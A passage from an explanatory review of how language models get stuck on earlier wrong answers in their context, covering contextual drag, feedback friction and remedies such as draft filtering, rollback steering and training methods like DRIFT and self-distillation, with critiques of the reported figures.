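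The weaker models can do worse than guessing. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 47.0% to 16.9% on GPQA, where each question has four options. Random guessing would score 25%, or 33% if it excluded the draft's answer. A score this low is hard to explain unless the model often repeats the draft's answer. More attempts don't fully make up for this. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B was right fell from 83% to 40%.

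Wrong drafts can also help. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on HMMT 2024 with two wrong drafts than with none, probably because the drafts came from stronger models and contained some useful steps.

The size of these drops doesn't carry over to ordinary chats. The problems were deliberately hard, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% on the full AIME 2024 without a draft. The mistakes were also mostly from other models and were shown in a user message. In a test closer to a real conversation, GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem repeatedly with its previous solution in view. Its accuracy fell over the rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts rose.

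The most dramatic example of contextual drag, GPT-OSS-20B's drop in accuracy, is partly an effect of the instruction to check the draft. Cheng and colleagues also ran the test without that instruction. Averaged over the four mathematics competitions, the model scored 50.7% with no draft, 40.1% with a wrong draft but no instruction, and 17.5% when it had to check the wrong draft, so the draft alone accounted for only about a third of the loss. The instruction made little difference to Nemotron-32B on AIME and raised its GPQA score by 10 points.

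### What the models copy

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what models take from a draft. In this puzzle, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or replaces one number or operation.

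Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is 4 × 8 − 6 + 2 = 28. Changing the plus to a minus corrects it, since 4 × 8 − 6 − 2 = 24. Another correct answer, 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), is several changes away because its expression tree has a different shape. The distance measures only how closely a solution resembles the draft, so a solution close to a wrong draft can still be correct.

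After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it than the solutions they wrote from scratch. This held even when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas, so they weren't simply following that suggestion.

The solutions' resemblance to the draft can't just be a side effect of more wrong answers. The clean-slate solutions were right more often, which by itself would put them further from the draft on average, because only a wrong answer can be identical to a wrong draft. But the models' solutions generally stayed closer to the draft even in runs where the models had judged it wrong. In those runs, five of the six open models tested came within 3.5 points of their clean-slate accuracy or exceeded it, so a draft can influence a solution without making it wrong.

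### Why the running sum looked different

These results seem to conflict with the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models that reasoned first stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. Yet Qwen3-32B, which also reasoned first, lost almost 24 points on AIME 2024 after reading a single wrong draft.

One proposal is that the models in the running sum worked out each step without looking back, whereas here they had to read the draft. If so, removing the instruction to check the draft should help. For Qwen3-32B, doing so raised accuracy slightly on three tasks and lowered it on five, and accuracy stayed below the clean-slate level on all eight. But this is only a partial test, because the shorter prompt still mentioned the draft and let the model adopt it. The pigeonholing experiments are a better test, because the user asked the question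 again with no instruction to read the old answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost accuracy, even though it reasoned before answering.

Another doubt arises because Sinha and colleagues score the running sum only by its change from the previous total. They would count an error if a model ignored a wrong total and correctly added up all the words again. If they also scored the experiment with planted errors this way, the models must have used at least the last total.

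A better explanation may be that the history contained little that could mislead the thinking models. Each round required a new number, so repeating the old one would not help, and the old replies contained no working to imitate. A draft, by contrast, contains both an answer to the current question and a method for reaching it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. One test would be to insert a wrong total into the running sum and ask a thinking model for the same total again.

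### Knowing that the draft is wrong

A model might follow a wrong draft because it doesn't recognize the error. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways on six of the open models. First, they stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. Then they looked at only the original runs in which the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. The table gives average accuracy over the four mathematics competitions.

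| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft labeled wrong | Model judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 18.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 31.3% | 60.4% |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9% | 48.9% | 55.0% | 71.4% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 70.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

The label recovered roughly half of the loss for the Nemotron and Qwen models. It did almost nothing for GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse. But the labeled prompt still included an instruction to check step by step, which had already caused most of GPT-OSS-20B's trouble, so the GPT-OSS failures are poor evidence that labels don't work.

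On multiple-choice questions, labeling a draft as wrong also rules out one option, so a model that uses the label well should score higher than it does with no draft. Five of the six models scored higher on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA, both Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B came within 3 points of their accuracy with no draft, which is less than full recovery by that standard.

The last column is harder to interpret because a model is more likely to spot the error in a draft when it understands the problem well. Runs with that understanding are therefore probably overrepresented here, which alone may explain why the Nemotron models scored above their clean-slate level. Losses in these runs are stronger evidence than gains because they appear despite this selection. After correctly rejecting the draft, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 20 points below its clean-slate average in mathematics, and both Qwen models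 and both GPT-OSS models scored 9 to 20 points below theirs on GPQA.

Failure to recognize the error therefore explains much of contextual drag, and perhaps all of it for the Nemotron models in mathematics, but it doesn't fully explain the drag in the other models. Cheng and colleagues suspect that models built on attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones, have no real way to reset their reasoning. The Nemotron results make it less likely that this limit applies to every such model.

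Neither test used a directed correction. The label was equivalent to saying "That is wrong", so the model still had to find the faulty step itself.

### Looking for the error inside the model

If models have an internal signal of their own errors, a correction could fail because that signal doesn't affect the answer. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal in attention heads, the small units that each carry a particular kind of information from earlier tokens to the current one.

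They had a model solve each problem up to eight times and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For every head, they averaged its output over the right solutions and over the wrong ones, and took the difference. Comparing solutions to the same problem removes whatever is due to the topic. From these differences they extracted a few main directions, the rows of a matrix B. If a is a head's output at some token and μ its average output in right solutions, the head's error score is

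d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

When the score passes a threshold, the software removes some or all of that part of the output and lets the model continue.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a few attention heads distinguished wrong solutions from right ones with a score above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Correcting the best of them raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.8% to 53.0%, but the 95% intervals for the two figures overlap. The 53.0% was also the best of several settings tried on the same 500 problems, and most of the others gave 49% to 50%. On grade-school mathematics, the gain was less than one percentage point.

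Li and colleagues describe the heads as drifting at the point where the error occurs, but they labeled each solution only by its final answer, so they can't tell whether the signal appears at the wrong step, before it or long afterward. Length could also contribute to the detection result, because they scored each solution by its highest value at any token, and a longer solution has more chances to reach a high one. Yang and Jia's experiments are more relevant to correction, since changing a model's internal representation of whether its answer was right changed how often it took the answer back. Li and colleagues tested no conversations or corrections, so their results can't yet explain why a model ignores a user's correction.

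### Confidence

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of feedback friction by asking which wrong answers resist correction. Their first suspect was overconfidence. They measured a model's confidence in its first answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

confidence = exp[(1/T) Σ ln pₜ]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. In five-digit multiplication, this measure of confidence had no significant relationship with the final accuracy of Llama 4 Scout or Llama 4 Maverick after feedback. On four other benchmarks, Scout's confidence predicted whether its first answer was right, but not how much feedback would help. The gains on GPQA were largest at moderate confidence, and those on TriviaQA showed no clear pattern.

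The gains are a crude measure, though. If a model already gets 90% of its most confident answers right, feedback can raise its accuracy on those answers by at most 10 points, however readily the model changes its answers. The share of wrong answers that feedback corrects would be a fairer measure.

Token probability may also measure the wrong kind of confidence, because it mostly reflects how well an answer follows from the steps written before it. Agreement across repeated samples did predict which answers were hardest to correct, so overconfidence remains a plausible cause.

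### Familiar subjects, long calculations and hard questions

A model might resist correction on subjects that appeared often in its training data. Jiang and colleagues tested this with PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes monthly Wikipedia page views for the people and things in each question and answer. They found no consistent relationship between page views and Llama 3.3's accuracy over the rounds of feedback. Page views only roughly indicate how often a subject appears in training data, but the questions Llama 3.3 answered best without feedback also had the highest accuracy after it. If familiarity caused resistance to correction, one would expect some sign of it in those questions.

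The number of steps didn't explain the resistance either. Llama 4 Scout initially got 2.2% of five-digit multiplications right and 0.9% of six-digit ones, yet it improved more on the six-digit problems. Jiang and colleagues suggest that harder problems leave more room for improvement, but the room was almost the same for both. Comparing two tasks that differ by one digit is also a weak test of whether long calculations are harder to correct.

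Jiang and colleagues last considered whether some questions are simply hard for every model. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models failed to solve, only 2 went unsolved by all three. The overlap was 1 of 141 in five-digit multiplication and largest on AIME, at 5 of 14. They conclude that failures mostly depend on the individual model.

The GPQA figures can support nearly the opposite conclusion. The strongest of the three, Maverick, failed only about 7 of the 198 questions, so the overlap could never have been large. Llama 3.3 shared 5 failures with it. Since Llama 3.3 failed 18 questions in all, or 9%, chance alone would predict less than one. Some questions do seem to be hard for both. (The counts need some caution. On AIME, Maverick supposedly shares 9 failures with Llama 3.3, but in the main results it failed only 8 problems.)

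These negative results rule out less than they seem to. They make familiarity unlikely as a main cause, but leave confidence and difficulty open.

### Patching one step

A model can accept a correction without updating the results that depend on it. In the coat example, it might change the tax from 8 to 6 but leave the total at 68. It might also correct the total but leave the price of three coats at 204.

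No experiment has isolated this failure, but there are signs of it. After the comment on its geometry problem, Llama 4 Scout mentioned the slanted edges but then treated the region as a square again. The mathematics model that Srivatsa and colleagues tested often changed later steps instead of the original error. In the Game of 24, models also kept parts of drafts they had rejected. When Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite a wrong draft before solving the problem, accuracy usually stayed below the clean-slate level.

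All of this is also compatible with plain copying. To distinguish copying from patching, researchers could plant a wrong step in a solution and mark which later lines depend on it. After a correction that names the wrong step, a model that patches would change that step and leave the dependent lines alone, while a model that copies would write the old step again.

### Changing the answer without improving it

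Some corrections fail because the model can't do what they ask. This can't be the main cause of contextual drag, since the same models solved the same problems more often without the draft. It could be the main cause of feedback friction, as the poor results in base-16 multiplication suggest. Most of the questions that Llama 3.3 never got right were ones it could rarely solve in a fresh context either. A comment on the old answer may not teach a model a method it lacks.

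In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) divide a model's response into two decisions: whether to accept an earlier answer and, if not, what to write in its place. They argue that failed corrections usually go wrong at the second decision. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions. In some runs, a model reviewed its own answer once. In others, three copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds, a method called debate.

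Models varied greatly in how often they changed their answers. When debating hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 9.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3%. In all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, most changed answers were wrong (53% to 94%).

The study counts every changed answer as a detected error, so a model that switches answers at random would also count as detecting errors. The label is inaccurate if many of the changed answers were originally right. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes replaced a right answer, but this is inconsistent with their own results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its GPQA answers, it changed 21.7% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. If the replaced answers had all been wrong, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points, but it fell by 2. The 9-point difference must come mostly from right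 answers that the model replaced with wrong ones, which would be roughly four in ten of its changes.

So GPT-4.1's main problem in that test was abandoning correct answers, which it did more often than it noticed an error and failed to fix it. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy, so revising can help even when most of the new answers are wrong. In the AIME debates, 84% of GPT-4.1's new answers were wrong, but accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

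The division into two decisions still helps tell failures apart. A reliable directed correction settles the first decision, because the user has shown that the old answer is wrong and where. If the model then gives a different wrong answer, it probably accepted the correction but couldn't use it to find the right answer. If it repeats the same wrong answer, it more likely copied that answer or rejected the correction. Studies that report only whether the final answer was right can't separate these cases. Nilayam and colleagues tested no directed corrections, so their percentages can't show how often each kind of failure follows one.

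### Can drift be reversed?

Yao makes the most pessimistic claim about corrections in a long chat, which is that drift can slow but never reverse as long as the conversation continues and nobody clears the context. Yao argues that a correction adds text without removing any, so even if the model revises its reply, the uncorrected version stays in the context and can influence every later reply. The user will also miss some errors, and these accumulate.

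The claim is about a different kind of drift, in which past interaction comes to outweigh the user's current wishes. Yao presents it as a prediction for future experiments and gives no mathematical proof or controlled test. But the argument would apply equally to a wrong total. If it held in that case, no model could regain the accuracy it has in a fresh conversation while its mistake remained in the context.

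Several results show that a wrong answer in the context need not prevent a right one. On GPQA, Nemotron-32B scored 64.9% with a labeled wrong draft in its prompt and 66.8% without any draft. Llama 3.3 eventually solved most of the GPQA questions it found hardest, with all its failed attempts still in its context. In Serval's ledger task, stating the right count before every message fixed a wrong count, even though the old wrong counts were still there. However, the comments and the stated counts gave the models new information, so these aren't clear cases of a model recovering from a mistake without help.

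Old text keeps some influence after a correction, so the reason behind the claim is better supported than the claim itself. In the Game of 24, the model's solutions remained closer to a draft it had rejected, even when its accuracy had recovered. In Serval's task, a single reminder sometimes fixed the count only temporarily. If drift means any lasting influence of earlier text, undoing it may well require removing that text. Accuracy can still return, but the user may have to correct the same mistake more than once.

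## What does bring the right answer back?

Remedies for error drift change the text the model reads, the way software picks its answers, or the model itself. To compare them, it helps to know what share of the lost accuracy each one brings back:

share recovered = (accuracy with the remedy − accuracy with the mistake) / (clean-slate accuracy − accuracy with the mistake)

Suppose a model solves 60% of problems in a fresh context but only 40% when an earlier mistake is in the context. A remedy that raises that 40% to 55% recovers 15 of the 20 lost percentage points, or 75% of the loss.

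### Starting again with everything in one message

A new chat removes the old mistake along with everything else, so accuracy should return to the clean-slate level if the user supplies all the details again. But the user has to collect those details and loses any correct work in the old chat.

Researchers have looked for ways to get the same benefit without a new chat. The table shows five, all with GPT-4o-mini giving the answers. The first two come from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and the other three from Liu and colleagues, who ran their own version of the experiment.

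| What the model reads | Score before | Score after | All details at once | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chat, with every message repeating all earlier details | 50.4 | 61.8 | 84.4 | 34% |
| Old chat, plus a final message with all the details | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 47% |
| A summary of the chat | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 | 3% |
| Facts from a memory tool | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 9% |
| A full request written by a mediator model | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |

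In the first two rows, the user's last message contains every detail, and the model still does much worse than without the old chat. The final restatement may score better only because it gives the model one more attempt. It is also harder to use in practice, since a developer can't know in advance which message will be the last.

The summary barely helped, and on database queries it lowered the score from 52.5 to 44.9. Liu and colleagues argue that remembering a fact is different from knowing how the user wants to apply it. Another possible reason is that a summary can preserve the model's wrong assumptions along with the user's facts. The mediator's rules guarded against that, but the mediator required an extra model call and a few failed conversations to learn from.

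A simpler option is to keep only the most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues got better results on their running-sum task by shortening the history. The method suits that task because the model needs only the word list and its last total, and older rounds add only length and errors. In an ordinary chat, the user often gives the important facts at the start, and this method drops those first. The turns it keeps also contain the error if the model has already settled on 68 for the price of the coat.

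### Rewriting or filtering a wrong draft

A wrong draft sometimes contains steps worth keeping. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to clean up such a draft before the model solves the problem.

In rewriting, the model revises the draft to improve it. In filtering, the model first writes a general strategy for the problem without looking at the draft, then keeps only the steps of the draft that are correct and useful under that strategy. With either method, the model then solves the problem with the cleaned-up draft in its context.

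On the GPQA science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no draft and 34.2% with a wrong draft. It scored 27.0% after rewriting the wrong draft and 58.4% after filtering it instead.

Rewriting and filtering are better compared with 22.7%, Qwen3-32B's score with the untouched wrong draft and no instruction to check it. The 34.2% comes from a prompt that included that instruction, which the tests of rewriting and filtering left out, so using it as the baseline makes rewriting look harmful. Against 22.7%, rewriting recovered about an eighth of the loss, and filtering recovered all of it.

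The difference probably comes from what the model has read when it first decides how to solve the problem. A model that rewrites a draft has already read the wrong solution, which can distort the revision just as it distorts new answers. In the coat example, it might tidy up the line 80 × 0.85 and keep the 0.85. A model that filters has already written "take off the discount, then tax what is left", and the line that nets the discount against the tax doesn't fit that plan. Filtering is also safe when it finds nothing useful, because removing every step of the draft leaves the model with a fresh start.

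Cheng and colleagues describe filtering as the more robust method, but averages over the six models they tested show that this depends on the task. CRUXEval tests reasoning about code. The "wrong draft" column again shows results without the instruction to check.

| Task | No draft | Wrong draft | After rewriting | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
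| GPQA (science) | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| CRUXEval (code) | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Filtering worked better than rewriting for all six models on GPQA, but rewriting worked better for four of the six on HMMT 2025. The averages also hide large differences between models. On HMMT 2025, filtering raised Nemotron-32B's score from 80.4% with no draft to 92.0%, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 45.8% with filtering, down from 58.6% with no draft.

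Both methods at least double the computation, and the amount grows with the number of drafts. Solving the problem again without the draft takes a single pass and gives clean-slate accuracy. Cleaning a draft is therefore worth the extra computation only if it gives higher accuracy than using no draft, as it did for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025.

### Describing the task before trying again

A related method has the model think about the task instead of the faulty answer. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, call it Self-Thought, and it works like this:

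1. The model answers the question.
2. It reads the question and its answer, and writes a template of the task that lists the variables, the constraints and the general type of problem.
3. It answers again, reading the question, its old answer and the template.

The models reviewed all their answers, so they could also change right ones to wrong ones. One round of this review raised average accuracy across five sets of puzzles and competition problems from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o. The two reasoning models gained less, with o3-mini going from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%. Ordinary self-criticism instead lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 25%.

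Nearly four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the Game of 24 and from sorting words alphabetically, where it reached 100%. These tasks have rules that a template can state in full. On chess positions with a checkmate in one move, the model gained less than three points.

The old answer stays in the context, and the model reads it even while writing the template. So a wrong attempt doesn't always prevent a good revision if the model has to describe the problem first. Giving the model the template without the old answer would show whether the template accounts for all of the improvement.

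### Drawing different answers

If a model keeps writing 68, software can make it more likely to write something else. Jiang and colleagues tried this with Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick while a critic with the answer key gave the models detailed comments. They started the temperature at zero and raised it by 0.15 after each failed round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved, because a question has many more wrong answers than right ones.

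They then added a rejection step. In each round the model wrote 25 answers, and the software removed any that matched an earlier failed answer. It then picked one of the rest at random, or any of the 25 if none were left. Suppose 15 of the 25 answers repeat the earlier wrong answer, 68, while 6 give the correct answer, 66, and 4 are new mistakes. A random pick from all 25 is right 24% of the time, but a pick from the 10 left after rejection is right 60% of the time.

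This gave better results than a rising temperature alone, on multiple-choice and other questions. Accuracy still stayed below the target that Jiang and colleagues set for a model that makes full use of the feedback. The method takes a lot of compute, at 25 answers per round, and it works only if someone knows that the earlier answers were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, part of the gain may come simply from ruling out wrong options.

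Lowering the temperature doesn't help a model that has gone wrong in a long chat. Results still vary widely between runs, even at a temperature of zero.

Unlike rejection, majority voting starts every attempt in a fresh context, so a mistake in one attempt can't carry over to another. Voting can be more accurate than a single answer from a fresh context, but it multiplies the computation by the number of attempts, and it can't fix a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

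### Rolling back inside the model

Tyen and colleagues needed human labels to know where to start a rollback. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, try to find that point without labels by watching for a sudden change inside the model while it writes.

Llama 3 8B processes each token through 32 layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers, or vector. The method looks at the vector h at layer 16 and compares its direction at token t with its direction one token earlier:

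c = (hₜ · hₜ₋₁) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖hₜ₋₁‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. At each token, the software then does the following:

1. It calculates c, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities that it reads off at layer 16.
2. If c is below −0.6 and the entropy is above 2.5, it treats the token as a turn for the worse. An entropy of 2.5 is about what a model would have if it were torn evenly between 12 tokens.
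3. It throws away that token and restores the model's stored state from just before it.
4. It picks one of 142 prepared "steering vectors", the one that best matches the current state, and adds a small amount of it to layer 16.
5. The model writes the token again and carries on.

The entropy condition is there because a reversal of direction alone is a poor sign of faulty reasoning. In fact, 78% of low-entropy reversals happened during correct reasoning.

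To prepare the steering vectors, Gupta and Kumar ran the model on 1,000 training problems. For each wrong answer, they took the internal state at the first reversal and subtracted it from the corresponding state from when the model read a correct solution. They then grouped similar differences. The vectors therefore contain information from correct solutions, which the model wouldn't have by itself.

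| Method | MATH-500 | Grade-school problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 28.8% | 79.8% | 8.3% |
| Instruction to check each step | 19.8% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of 16 | 36.2% | 88.1% | 8.3% |
| Rollback with steering | 44.0% | 81.6% | 8.3% |

Rollback beat the vote on MATH-500 and used less than a fifth as many tokens. The vote was clearly better on grade-school problems, and neither method helped on the 60 AIME problems.

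Despite its name, the method goes back only one token. If the model netted the percentages three lines earlier, those lines stay in the context, and the method can only push what the model writes next in a better direction. In a test on 200 problems, it detected only about 27% of the failures, and about a fifth of its alarms were on problems the model would have solved anyway.

The method used about three times as many tokens as ordinary generation, but it rolled back only 1.6 times per problem on average, and each rollback replaces a single token. The model must therefore have written much longer solutions, and the extra working could explain part of the gain. Gupta and Kumar tested only fresh problems, so nobody knows yet whether the method would help a model correct a wrong answer it gave several messages earlier.

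### Training a model to try again

The remedies so far don't change the model's weights. Training can change how the model responds to a mistake in its context, but the obvious method, fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, tends to work poorly. The model learns to give better first answers but makes few real changes to them.

SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method from 2024, was an early attempt to train models to revise their answers. The model answers each problem twice. Nam and colleagues describe the training as keeping the first answers close to the original model's and rewarding the second answer for improving on the first. Without the constraint on first answers, a model could earn its reward by solving the problem on the first try and never learn to revise. UFO, from 2025, trains a model in longer conversations in which the user only replies with something like "Try again".

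Both methods have to generate new conversations throughout training, which is slow. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, generate them only once:

1. The original model attempts each problem several times, in separate conversations. After a wrong answer it gets a fixed message, "Incorrect. Please think again.", and it has up to five turns.
2. Software gives each conversation a score R. A solved conversation gets γᴸ⁻¹, where L is the number of turns and γ is slightly below 1, so that quick solutions count for more. An unsolved one gets 0. Both lose points for repeating an answer.
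3. The software turns the score into a weight, exp(R/β), and divides it by the average weight for the same problem.
4. The model trains on the last reply of each conversation, with the earlier failures in its context. Replies with a high weight influence it more.

With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for instance, a problem solved on the first turn scores 1 and one solved on the third turn scores 0.81. The first-turn solution then has about 7 times the weight of the third-turn one, which has about 3,300 times the weight of a failure. The model is trained only on the last reply so that it doesn't learn to imitate the earlier ones, which were all wrong.

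The table shows average scores over six mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. A problem counts as solved if any of up to five answers is right.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on single answers | 51.7% | 49.9% |
| SCoRe, two turns | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| UFO, five turns | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT, five turns | 60.5% | 55.6% |

DRIFT matches UFO while using about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is less fair to SCoRe, which was trained for two turns but tested over five.

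Some of these gains come from better guessing. On GPQA, DRIFT raised Qwen2.5 3B from 47.9% to 72.7%, but five tries let it go through all four options. The trained model repeats itself less than before, but still too often. On the mathematics benchmarks, where eliminating options doesn't help, its average rose from 34.8% to 49.5%. The message in training never includes the location of the mistake, so the results don't show how well these models would use a correction that does.

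### Training a model to restart

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, the model that suffered most from wrong drafts, to drop a draft once it finds an error. They built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones:

- For a wrong draft, they took a check by the same model that correctly ended in the verdict "Incorrect". They attached a solution that the model had written without ever seeing the draft.
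- For a correct draft, they took a check that ended in "Correct" and attached a standard passage that reuses the draft's answer.

The model then trained to reproduce these texts token by token. The examples are meant to teach it to start over after an "Incorrect" verdict, but not to ignore every draft.

| Test | No draft | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training | Share recovered |
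|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 67% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 6% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 22% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 18% |

The large gain on AIME 2024 comes from only 10 problems, and the gains on the other three tests are much smaller. Part of the difficulty is that the model can restart only after it has noticed the error. In runs where it judged the draft incorrect, training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 52.9%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 43.3% to 38.7%.

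Across the four tests, the trained model averaged about 27% when given a wrong draft, well below the 40.1% that the untrained model reached without being told to check the draft.

### Training on planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues adapt a type of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question, software rewards a right answer, and an update makes rewarded answers more likely. They add a wrong answer to some prompts, either as the user's suggestion or as something the assistant has already said. The model is rewarded only if it still reaches the right answer.

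With mistakes in the context, three small models trained with planted mistakes scored 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the mistakes were the assistant's, and 60% higher when they were the user's. These gains are relative to ordinary training, so they don't show how much of the models' accuracy without mistakes in the context was recovered. The gains also vary widely between models. After reading three wrong answers, Gemma 2 2B scored 70.9% on school science questions with ordinary training and 88.3% with planted mistakes. Qwen3 4B scored about 95% with either method, so it had little room to improve.

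The model may also learn to avoid whatever answer it finds in the context, which is simpler than reasoning past a mistake and can earn rewards if every planted answer is wrong. On GPQA, Gemma 2 2B scored 4.0% after ordinary training and 33.8% after training with planted mistakes. A model that ruled out the planted option and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%.

Nam and colleagues also found that the gains do not necessarily carry over to a model's repeated attempts at the same problem. They point out that the model has to resist its old answers and also solve a problem that it may not have been able to solve in the first place. Their training mainly helps it resist the old answers.

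### Learning from its own single-message answers

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports the most complete recovery so far. It uses the model as its own teacher, since a model does much better when all the details come in one message.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model studies conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details, and answers only when it has everything. The final answers in these conversations are the model's own correct ones from the single-message version. After this stage, the model waits too often. The second stage is called self-distillation:

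1. A copy of the original model, the teacher, reads all the details in one message and writes an answer.
2. The model in training, the student, goes through the same task in pieces and writes its own reply to each message.
3. After the last piece, software feeds the teacher's answer to both models, token by token, and records the probabilities that each gives to every possible next token.
4. It measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

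For the distance, Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p is the teacher's set of probabilities, q the student's and m the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

It is zero when teacher and student agree completely. The student learns much more from each conversation than it would from a single reward at the end, because every token of the answer gives a signal.

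The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | All details at once | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

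After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% with the first stage alone. Adding the second stage raised this to 60.0% with ready-made replies in the middle of the conversation, and to 71.7% with the model's own replies, which it also has to build on in use. When Llama 3.1 8B instead taught the smaller 3B model in the conventional way, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.7%.

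The training has moderate drawbacks. Only the smallest model clearly got worse at responding to single messages, with its score falling from 60.2% to 52.6%. Most of the models wrote 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation after training, because they no longer produced long answers based on guesses. With a little extra training, the models also improved on database queries and on commands to other software.

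This method prevents mistakes more than it repairs them, because a model that waits for the details has no early wrong answer to stick to. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, the user gave false values and corrected them later, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as it did with an ordinary user. But the user was correcting their own mistake, which is easier for a model to accept than a correction of its own reasoning.

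### The price of distrust

Training a model to rely less on its context can also make it discard correct work. After the restart training, GPT-OSS-20B did notably worse when the draft was correct, even though half of its training examples had taught it to reuse correct drafts. Cheng and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and using the context. The loss matters because correct drafts normally help a model a great deal.

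Whether such training pays depends on how often the context is right. Let q be the share of cases in which the earlier work is correct, g the accuracy gained when it is wrong, and l the accuracy lost when it is correct. Training helps overall only if

(1 − q)g > ql

If the training raises accuracy by 20 points when the earlier work is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the earlier work is correct, it helps overall as long as less than 80% of the earlier work is correct. A tool that shows the model only failed attempts easily meets that condition. In everyday chats with a good model, most earlier answers are right, so the same training could lower accuracy overall.

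Many of the experiments can't detect this loss because they contain only wrong context. The DRIFT conversations end at the first right answer, so they never challenge the model on a right answer. A fair test would give the same model both correct and wrong drafts, in roughly the proportions it will encounter in use.

Starting a new chat also discards correct work, but the user decides when to do it. Someone who has just seen the same error message for the fourth time has good reason to think the context is bad, and restarting that chat doesn't affect the work in their other chats.

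### What a user can do

The best-supported advice is to stop arguing and start a new chat, with all the requirements in the first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends this and reports that users of the programming tool Cursor reached the same conclusion from experience.

The paper also suggests asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the resulting list to the new chat. That saves typing, but the user should read the list first because it may include the model's own assumptions. Plain summaries also helped very little in the tests by Liu and colleagues. In the coat example, the list should contain the price, the discount and the tax rate, but not the 68.

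If the user knows what went wrong, it makes sense to state the correction in the new message as a fact about the problem, such as "the tax applies to the reduced price". The model then has the correction without the faulty working. Nobody has tested this directly against a correction in the old chat, but it combines two things that each helped separately, a clean context and more information. The user can also include steps they have checked, since correct work in the context usually improves the answer.

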